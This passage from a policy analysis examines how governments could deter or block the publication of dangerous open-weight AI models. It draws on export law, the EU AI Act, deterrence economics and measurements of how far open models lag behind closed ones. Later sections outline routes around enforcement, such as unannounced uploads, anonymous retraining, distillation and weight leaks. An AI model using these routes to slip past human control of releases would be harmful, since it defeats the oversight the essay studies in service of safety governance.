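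Whether defences are enough depends on how long they take to put in place. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog dri.es, argues for rules aimed at whoever controls each decision, and for blocking a release only if such rules could not prevent a serious danger in time. By this test, a model that helps with phishing should usually be released, because email filters and banks can adapt within months. A model that gave thousands of people a workable recipe for a pandemic virus should not be released, because better vaccines and screening might take years.

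### Where the law stops

American export controls stop applying to model weights once the owner publishes them. The rules exclude published software and technology, meaning anything the owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer might therefore need a licence to send its weights to a customer in Beijing, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including that customer.

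The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious American attempt to control weights, also exempted open models. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, and it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Developers could not send these weights to the most restricted group of countries, which included China. Elsewhere, only companies from the most trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged at the time that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

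The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since nobody had reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The exemption was sensible, but it let any developer in the world loosen the American controls by publishing a more powerful open model.

A model is still closed while its developer is training it, even if the developer plans to publish it later. One provision of the rule might have mattered at this stage. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, cloud firms were supposed to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign companies wanted help training a covered model. The rule had little chance to work, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, and the department's enforcement officials were told not to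 enforce it. The department did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it issued the rule on rented computing.

Congress or BIS could narrow the exclusion for published material. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The objection about identity checks matters only before publication. For weights already in circulation, a new licence requirement would bind American hubs and companies, but it could not retrieve copies already stored in China.

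Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models cannot avoid these rules by using an open licence, because the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those that pose a systemic risk.

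This power could be as effective against a hosted model as the American order to Anthropic. It would do much less against open weights, because the request would go only to the provider and not to the other people who hold copies. European companies that had built products on the model would still have good reason to replace it.

The Commission might find some of those people too. According to the framework, someone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or risks becomes a provider under the Act's code of practice. The Commission could then ask a company that had retrained and republished a dangerous model to withdraw its version, but it could not make the same request of an anonymous account on a torrent site.

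## When the threat of punishment can prevent a release and when it cannot

A fine cannot retrieve published weights, but the threat of one may persuade a developer not to publish them. Whether the threat works depends on what the developer expects to gain from publishing and what penalty it expects.

### Weighing the gain against the punishment

In the simplest model, a releaser compares its gain, G, with a punishment of size S that it expects with probability p. The threat deters it if

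p × S > G

Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets expects to gain $0.8 billion from publishing a model and sees a 50% chance of punishment. The government cannot take more than the firm owns, so the firm's expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. The firm therefore publishes, even if the release will cause $10 billion of harm, because the harm falls on other people.

A larger fine would make no difference. For the expected fine to equal the harm, the government would have to set it at $20 billion, which the firm could not pay. Making punishment more likely would help, since the expected loss can exceed the gain when the chance of punishment is above 80%. Research on ordinary crime also supports this approach. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025), a review for policymakers, concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment has the most influence on what people do. Company boards may reason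 differently from individual offenders, but they can also discount a penalty they never expect to pay.

Actual penalties may be much smaller than a firm's assets. A firm with a turnover of $1 billion that defied the European Commission would risk a fine of up to about $30 million under the AI Act's 3% limit. Even if the fine were certain, the firm would still profit from a release that gained it $0.8 billion. Prison is a stronger threat, because directors who would risk the company's money may not be willing to risk going to prison.

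A release is harder to deter than many other acts, because the releaser usually keeps what it wanted. In a study of Cold War strategy, Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, gives Alexander George's condition for deterring a military attack:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability of retaliation, C and R are the attacker's costs and damage, and B is its benefit. The factor (1 − p) means that the attacker expects to benefit only if nobody retaliates. At p = 50%, a punishment slightly larger than the benefit is enough. For a releaser that keeps its benefit either way, the punishment has to be more than twice the benefit. A court could narrow this gap by confiscating profits, but it could not take away the satisfaction of someone who wanted the model to be freely available.

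### Shavell on when the law should act

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares making people follow safety rules in advance with making them pay for harm afterwards. Which a state should use depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

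A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns this into mathematics. A party spends x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. If the party has assets y and victims sue with probability q, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

The last term is the harm or the party's assets, whichever is smaller. The best choice for society would minimise x + p(x) × h instead. The party would make that choice only if a lawsuit were certain and it could pay in full. The firm in the example has a 50% chance of being sued (q = 0.5) and assets worth a tenth of the harm, so it would take precautions against a $10 billion disaster as if the damage were $0.5 billion.

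A safety rule applies whether or not the firm could pay for the damage from an accident. But in Shavell's model, the regulator knows only the average risk, so a single rule is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Rules do better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely enough, firms' assets are low enough, or firms pose similar risks.

Knowledge about the risk of a release is divided between the developer and the government. The developer knows its training data and test results, which is a reason to leave the decision to the developer and hold it liable for mistakes. A government may know more about biological weapons or about what criminals are attempting. In Shavell's extended model, firms that underestimate a danger the regulator understands are even more careless under liability alone. Neither can predict everything people will do with retrained copies.

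Developers' limited ability to pay for harm favours control before publication. Shavell notes that even a large firm's potential for harm is often great relative to its assets. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could do more damage than any AI company could pay for, and a university laboratory or an individual could pay for far less.

The threat of punishment is also weaker when a developer has a chance of escaping a lawsuit. Victims of a fraud may never learn which model the criminals used, and may struggle to sue even if they do. Ramakrishnan, in a law article on AI, lists open-source release among the limits on the scope of products liability, the law under which people sue over defective products. If the developer is abroad, courts in its home country may refuse to enforce a judgment for damages.

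Administrative cost depends on how many models the enforcer tries to control. Courts hear only the cases in which something has gone wrong, whereas inspectors would have to examine every model in advance. Inspecting the nearly three million public repositories on Hugging Face would be impractical, but inspecting models from the few developers that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training would be manageable. Leaving aside the harm of wrongly blocking a useful model, Shavell's conditions therefore support checks before publication for the most powerful models and liability for most others.

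### Punishing the release or punishing the harm

A state that relies on penalties still has to decide what to penalise. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who acts and the stage at which they act. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) examines timing further. The state can prevent an act, punish the act whether or not it does harm, or punish only when harm follows. To protect a reservoir, it can put up a fence, fine anyone who pollutes the water, or make polluters pay when somebody falls ill.

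The threat of punishment for an act itself can deter people with far fewer assets than the threat of punishment only if the act causes harm. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the benefit, so the act is undesirable. If the state punishes only after harm, the threat works only on someone with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the state always punishes the act itself, assets of 50 are enough.

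A penalty for publishing weights without permission can deter a firm when a penalty for the resulting harm would not, because publication is easy to observe, while the harm may come years later and be impossible to trace. Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and would gain $0.8 billion by publishing. If it knew it would lose everything for publishing without permission, it would not publish. If it could lose its assets only after a proven disaster, and put the chance of that at 10%, its expected loss would be $0.1 billion, which is less than the gain.

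It is difficult for the state to decide which releases are dangerous before anything has happened. Shavell observes that safety rules tend to cover things that are easy to judge. An inspector can check whether a hotel has sprinklers, but it is harder to decide how much wood the owner may keep in the basement. A comparable rule for weights might require a developer to complete certain tests before publishing. An inspector could verify compliance without having to predict everything people might do with the model.

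Under Shavell's theory, when the government knows little about a danger, there is reason to wait until harm occurs, because harm is evidence of which acts were dangerous. Waiting can be a reasonable way to learn about a hosted model, since the government can have it switched off after the first serious incident. With published weights, the government can apply what it learns only to the next model, while people go on misusing the first.

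### Deterrence by denial

Cold War strategists also studied how to discourage an opponent by convincing it that it would fail. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, uses the work of the political scientist Glenn Snyder to explain how this differs from threatening punishment. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable pain after an attack. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will not succeed without unacceptable losses. In a passage that Yamashita quotes, Snyder also separated deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces its capability, though the same fortress can do both.

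Preventive measures can also deter people before anyone has to use them. An employee who knows the company's security system would stop a large file from leaving the building may never try to copy the weights. A developer that expects to lose its computing power halfway through training may not start.

Denial can also work by reducing the reward for publishing. If hubs and hosts in large markets refuse to offer a banned model, its developer will win fewer customers. Suppose this halves the gain in the example to $0.4 billion. The expected punishment of $0.5 billion, which was too small before, is now enough. Measures that an enforcer would use after publication can therefore help prevent publication, if the developer expects them. They would not discourage a releaser who only wants copies to exist.

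Yamashita, following Snyder, writes that deterrence by punishment threatens greater harm than deterrence by denial, but the punishment is generally less likely to happen and its size is harder to estimate. It is less likely partly because the punisher may hesitate for fear of retaliation. A government that sanctions a foreign AI company faces a smaller version of this risk, since the other country may restrict trade in return. Denying chips to a developer can also provoke retaliation, but once a working barrier is in place, the government doesn't have to decide after each offence whether to risk a new dispute.

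Snyder thought denial could also make a threat of punishment more believable. One of Snyder's examples is an American tripwire force on an ally's border. It might be too weak to stop an invasion, but an invader would have to kill American soldiers, and the United States could then hardly stay out of the war. A licensing system could work similarly. A developer that published after inspectors had told it to wait could not plausibly call the release a misunderstanding, and the government would find it embarrassing to do nothing.

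### Why a releaser might not believe the threat

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) treats a threat as a promise to do something that one would rather not do when the time comes. If the other side can see this reluctance, it may ignore the threat.

A government may not carry out its threat to punish a release. Once the weights are public, punishing the releaser would recover none of the copies, and the government would have to pay legal fees or give up trade or diplomatic goodwill. A government that considered only the present case might decide not to punish the releaser. A releaser who foresees this will publish, however severe the threatened penalty is.

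The June order to Anthropic did not have this weakness, because pressure on the company could still have worked after a refusal.

The usual reply is that punishing a releaser keeps the next threat credible. Suppose the punishment costs the government $2 billion and another release would cause $10 billion of harm. If the punishment lowers the chance of another release by 30 percentage points, it prevents $3 billion of expected harm and is worth its cost. If it lowers the chance by only 10 points, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm, which is less than it costs.

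Punishing a developer after a release in order to deter others makes sense when the government expects a long series of moderately harmful releases. The case for it is much weaker when the concern is a single disastrous one. If the first release gives everyone the ability that the government most feared, preventing later releases does little good. Other developers also have to believe that they would be punished for doing the same. If the government punishes a firm from a rival country, a firm from an allied country may conclude that it would be spared.

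A threat of punishment can be believable even when the harm cannot be undone. Convicting a murderer does not bring back the victim, but people still expect the state to prosecute, because prosecutors and courts do not reconsider in each case whether it is worth the trouble. The threat of punishment under a domestic law against publishing certain weights could be just as believable. It is less believable when a government has to decide whether to sanction a foreign company or ruin a domestic one that it regards as a national asset.

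Schelling's general remedy is for the threatener to make it harder for itself to back down. A legislature could make the penalty mandatory. A government could also demand a deposit before training begins and keep it if the weights appear online, which would require no lawsuit or foreign court. Schelling also suggests dividing a large threat into smaller ones, so that the threatener can show early on that it will carry them out. Publication is a single act, but an enforcer could punish earlier steps separately. It could penalise an unlicensed training run, and then a refusal to admit inspectors, while the weights were still private.

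For a threat to work, the developer must also believe that complying will spare it from punishment. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, argues that threats fail when targets think they are "damned if they do and damned if they don't". A Chinese developer that expects the United States to tighten chip controls whether or not it releases a model has little reason to hold the model back. Doubt that complying would help, as well as doubt that punishment will follow a release, could weaken a warning like the July 2026 sanctions threat over Kimi K3.

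### Why one undeterred developer is enough

A threat that deters most developers may still fail to keep a capability private, because any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this can happen even when everyone means well. Several people can each take an action alone, and each estimates whether it would be good for the world. If the action is harmful, most of them may see this, but the person with the highest estimate may wrongly judge it beneficial and go ahead.

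If each of N developers has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a release has a true value of −1, and developers' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the release would do good. The chance of at least one release is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

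Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the design together to publish it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny. The US government obtained a court order in 1979 to stop the article, but blocking one publisher did not keep the information secret. After another publication printed similar information, the government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published its article.

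People who publish on principle are hard to deter because they count the benefit to the world as part of their gain, but they may be easier to persuade. Bostrom and colleagues advise them to consider what it would mean if they were the most optimistic member of the group. A developer that alone thinks a release is safe should ask why the others have held back. In one version of their model, each of two developers should publish only if it estimates the value of release at more than 0.54. With four developers, that threshold rises to 1.

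The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that independent action has often been valuable, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support more conformity. This is a serious objection to making every developer wait for general agreement, but a weaker one to restricting a few very dangerous models, since a developer can still publish later if the fears prove unfounded.

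The unilateralist's curse can also weaken enforcement. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises when any one member of a group can block a plan, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If an agreement between states required unanimity before they could punish a release, one reluctant member could block the punishment, and developers would know this in advance.

### What threats and prevention achieve together

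Suppose ten developers could publish a dangerous model, and threats have a 95% chance of deterring each one. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one release. To reduce that risk to 10% with threats alone, the enforcer would need an almost 99% chance of deterring each developer.

If preventive action blocks 80% of the remaining attempts, each developer's chance of publishing falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one release falls to about 10%. The table compares the two tools, assuming that every developer would try to publish without the threat.

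| Policy | Chance that a given developer publishes | At least one release from 10 developers | At least one release from 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking alone | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Threat alone | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| Threat and blocking | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Blocking releases without threatening punishment works poorly because the enforcer faces too many attempts. The threat of punishment reduces the number of attempts and might also let inspectors watch the remaining developers more closely.

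The 10% figure depends on which developers the enforcer fails to block. Suppose it can completely block eight of them but cannot block the other two, which are in a hostile country. If threats still deter each of those two with 95% probability, the chance of a release is again about 10%. But developers beyond the reach of inspectors are often beyond the reach of courts too. If threats deter each of the two with only 50% probability, the chance of a release is 75%, even with the other eight completely blocked.

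Threats work best on large companies in the enforcer's own country, because the government knows who they are, they have a lot to lose, and their directors can go to prison. Preventive rules are still a useful supplement. In Shavell's model, combining rules with liability is usually best, and the rules can then be less strict, because liability gives the firms that pose the greatest risks a reason to do more than the rules require. When firms are very unlikely to be sued, or own very little, liability adds nothing to the rules.

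A fine may not deter a start-up close to bankruptcy. The firm may see a spectacular release as its last chance to attract investors, and the fine would only take money it is about to lose anyway. The threat of prison might still deter its founders. A preventive measure, such as requiring the cloud company that rents it chips to stop an unlicensed training run, would work regardless of the firm's finances.

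Someone who leaks weights anonymously expects to get away with it, so even the threat of a long prison sentence may do little to deter them. The leaker's employer is easier to influence. A law that penalised companies for losing control of dangerous weights would give them a reason to restrict access and install security that could stop a leak. It would also discourage them from sharing weights with outsiders as freely as Meta shared LLaMA's.

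The more a foreign company needs the enforcer's customers, banks or chips, the more vulnerable it is to threats. Sanctions could badly hurt a developer that earns most of its revenue abroad, but they might mean little to one that sells mainly at home and has its government's support. Preventive action against such a company also depends on what it has to import. If it has enough domestic chips, it could finish and publish a model despite preventive action and the threat of sanctions.

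States are the hardest to control. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, at an American research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes a coalition that would give members access to its computing power and deny advanced chips to states that stayed outside. If a state pursued a prohibited project, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. The proposal cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered severe sanctions, but the sanctions did not prevent it from building the weapons. The harsher measures could stop a release, but only if the coalition learned of the project while the model was still private.

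## How much warning enforcers have before publication

An enforcer that wants to stop a release has to learn of it while the weights are still private. It can watch the developer, or watch what other companies' models can do. Release warning time is the time between the first sign that a developer will publish a particular model and the day it does. Capability warning time is the time between a closed model showing a dangerous ability and an open weight model matching it.

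Enforcers can have much more warning if they start preparing when a closed model reaches a given capability than if they wait for a developer to announce an open release at that level. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights eleven days later. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a closed model had reached Kimi K3's general level 95 days before the weights came out. An enforcer that waited for Moonshot's announcement had eleven days. One that started preparing when the closed model appeared had about three months, but for most of that time it could not have been sure which developer would catch up.

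### From chips to upload

Buying chips is the earliest step that an outsider can see. The research group Epoch AI tracks imports of AI chips by country and has studied one of China's largest data centres. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Enforcers can use such figures to see who could train a large model, perhaps a year or more ahead. They can't tell from the figures what the chips' owner will train or whether it will publish the result, because the same chips could run a closed model for paying customers.

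Pretraining comes next. This is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Epoch AI examined 38 language models published since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It also estimated how long a run can get before it stops making economic sense. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more training time but commits it to older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years is worth

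L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's estimates are that better methods make training three times as efficient each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing for the money. This gives

L = 1 / ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027.

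Nine months is the upper limit on warning, and open models may give less because they have needed much less computing than the largest closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, a reasonable rate for an H100, 10,000 chips could finish a run of that size in 17 days. With 2,000 chips it would take twelve weeks, which would give an enforcer more time, but the smaller site would be harder to find. An outside observer may be able to tell from a data centre's power use that the machines are busy, but it is much harder to tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

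After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions, write code and use tools. This can make the model much more capable without a new pretraining run. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and credited all of the improvement to further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after the open weight release of GLM-5.2. Some of the work may have begun before that release, but an enforcer watching only for large new pretraining runs would have missed the development of GLM-5.3.

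Developers of closed models often let outside experts test a model before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the results by hand. The longest recent case is GPT-5, which OpenAI gave to the testing organisation METR four weeks before release. At the other extreme, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another testing group, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

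The compilation covers only cases in which somebody disclosed the dates, so typical access may be longer or shorter. A newer example falls within the same range. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026, 13 days before the public got it. However, a partner may be a customer rather than a safety tester.

All of these are closed models from American companies, and an enforcer can't count on similar access to an open model from a foreign developer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. So for many open models, the authorities can't start testing until the hosted launch, when everyone else gets access too.

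Recent hosted launches have preceded the weights by about two weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026) and published the weights twelve days later. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). No technical obstacle prevents a developer from publishing the weights at the same time as the announcement.

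Two weeks is enough for a quick test but not for a thorough one. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) seven days after the model's hosted launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. The tests were selective and limited by the way Moonshot was hosting the model. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and on average got through 17 of its 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. CAISI's fuller report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's weights came out. At that pace, a full report on Kimi K3 would also have come after the planned release.

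| Stage | How long it lasts | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Months or years | Imports, construction, power connections |
| Pretraining | A few weeks to about nine months | Busy machines, but not what they are doing |
| Later training | About two months from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | Very little |
| Outside testing | Three working days to four weeks | Whatever the developer lets testers disclose |
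| Hosted launch | 11 to 14 days in three recent cases | The model's abilities and often a date for the weights |
| Upload | Hours | Nothing until the page is public |

Warning time starts only when there is some sign that the developer will publish this particular model, so enforcers can't calculate it by adding up these stages. For a company that has published its last several models, like Moonshot, credible news that it is training another one might be enough. Past behaviour is a weaker guide to Alibaba, which has published the weights of some Qwen models and offered others only as hosted services. An enforcer with inspectors or informants inside a developer might get several months of warning, while one that relies on announcements should plan for less than two weeks.

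### How far open models trail closed ones

Until the summer of 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind the United States, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Several groups have since tried to measure how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, whatever country they come from.

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day, it measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them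 many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

This test is lenient because an open model that is probably a little worse still counts as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Enforcers should probably prefer the lenient test, since a model that is nearly as capable may be nearly as dangerous.

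Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. The first is that companies don't always release their best closed models. The second is that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found something similar. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

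Researchers have measured hacking more than any other dangerous ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and on simulated networks that models had to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, the open weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

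AISI warned against using this result to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that April. A later test gives a partial answer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It did so even though Moonshot had cut hacking data from the model's training. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

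In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of the index. Mantell and Stewart give scores of 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 and 165 for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

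An enforcer needs to know how far an open model lags behind closed ones on the day its weights come out. The figure of six to seven months is instead how old GLM-5.3's level of ability was in October, and Z.ai had planned to publish the weights at the end of August. If it kept to that schedule, they came out between four and five months after the first of these closed models to score above 160. Raschka's figures also show the lag growing after release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

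Other methods give broadly similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. A Lyptus Research study found a lag of 5.7 months for offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test that involves assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. The longest recent estimate is CAISI's eight months for overall ability, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

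| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Raschka, five releases | General | 64 to 175 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Digital Watch, on DeepSeek V4 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
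| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |

It isn't clear whether open models catch up faster in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that they do, but Epoch AI's suggest the opposite. These figures also aren't a reliable guide to biology, where an open model's lag could be quite different.

### Why an average lag is not a guaranteed delay

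Raschka lists five major open releases, with lags of 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days. The longest is for Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger open model, had already been available for four weeks, so Ergo's lag is a poor measure of how long the world had to prepare. The other four lags average 90 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 64 days, so an enforcer that had planned on 90 would have been 26 days late.

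The same number of months can also cover more progress than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four and probably six months behind closed models, a smaller gap than before, but added that "the months are denser now". If closed models improve more each month, an open model that stays four months behind brings a bigger jump in ability, and defenders have more to do in the same time.

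Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also leave out the time a closed model exists before launch. Suppose a company has a model in January that can break into a bank's network. The company launches it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, which understates the company's seven-month technical lead but is accurate for an enforcer that first heard of the ability in April. An enforcer would have had the extra three months only if it could see the model in January.

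If the company never launched the model or told anyone about it, the open model might be the first public sign of the ability. Everyone outside the company would then have zero capability warning time, however far ahead the company was.

### A time budget

Here is a hypothetical case. A closed model shows a dangerous ability, and an open model will match it after 195 days, the middle of Epoch AI's range of six to seven months. The enforcer needs 45 days to recognise the danger, 90 to agree on what to do and 30 to identify the open model that is about to catch up. This leaves

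195 − 45 − 90 − 30 = 30 days

to stop the release. None of these durations is a measurement. The 45 days may be too many, given that CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 in 22. A single government can also agree on something in far less than 90 days, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable 5 three days after launch, while a group of states might need years.

The table shows what happens if the lag is four months instead, and if the enforcer has decided on its response in advance and needs only ten days to confirm it.

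| Case | Lag | Recognise | Agree | Identify | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 195 | 45 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Response settled in advance | 195 | 45 | 10 | 30 | 110 |
| Shorter lag | 120 | 45 | 90 | 30 | −45 |
| Shorter lag, response settled in advance | 120 | 45 | 10 | 30 | 35 |

Settling the response in advance saves 80 days, more than the 75 days lost from the lag. An enforcer could also save time by looking for the open model during the negotiations.

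Even in the original example, the enforcer can't rely on having 30 days. Suppose the lag follows a bell curve around 195 days with a standard deviation of 30 days, which is about the spread among the four releases that average 90 days. The open model then has a 16% chance of appearing before the enforcer finishes preparing. Four releases are too few to establish the real spread, and lags that are longer on average may also vary more.

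Release warning time separately limits how long an enforcer has to act. If the first sign of a particular model is a hosted launch twelve days before its weights are uploaded, the enforcer has twelve days to act against that developer, even if it recognised the danger and settled its response months ago. The earlier work still helps, because the enforcer can spend all twelve days on stopping the release instead of finding out what the model can do.

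### How the warning can disappear

A developer that fears interference can upload the weights without announcing them, which gives no warning to anyone without a source inside the company. Threatening developers that announce their plans may encourage unannounced releases, so an enforcer that starts using announcements for warning risks losing them.

Further training of an existing open model can have the same effect. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, but anyone else with enough computing power could have started from the same public weights. An enforcer would have to watch everyone able to retrain a leading open model, including people it has never heard of. One of them could publish the improved version anonymously.

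Distillation mainly shortens capability warning time. A competitor can train on a hosted model's answers as soon as that model launches, which may be much quicker than developing the ability independently. thezvi called Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled". It is less clear how well distillation works for dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the closed models refused to answer most hacking questions, because Kimi K3 would then have had few hacking answers to train on.

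A leak can eliminate both kinds of warning. If someone stole a leading closed model and published its weights, that model would become the first open model with the dangerous ability. The thief could publish them on the day the company finished training, before any outside tester had seen the model. LLaMA leaked after Meta had shared it with researchers, but a thief could take weights that a company had never shared with anyone.

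A model can also become more capable after it is published, without a new release. The Decoder reports that when researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (fragments of text) on a task instead of two million, the length of hacking tasks it could complete rose from about three hours of human work to ten and a half. Users of a published model can likewise spend more on each task or build better software around it. If that takes the model past a dangerous threshold, it is too late for enforcers to prevent its publication.

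### Using the time for defence

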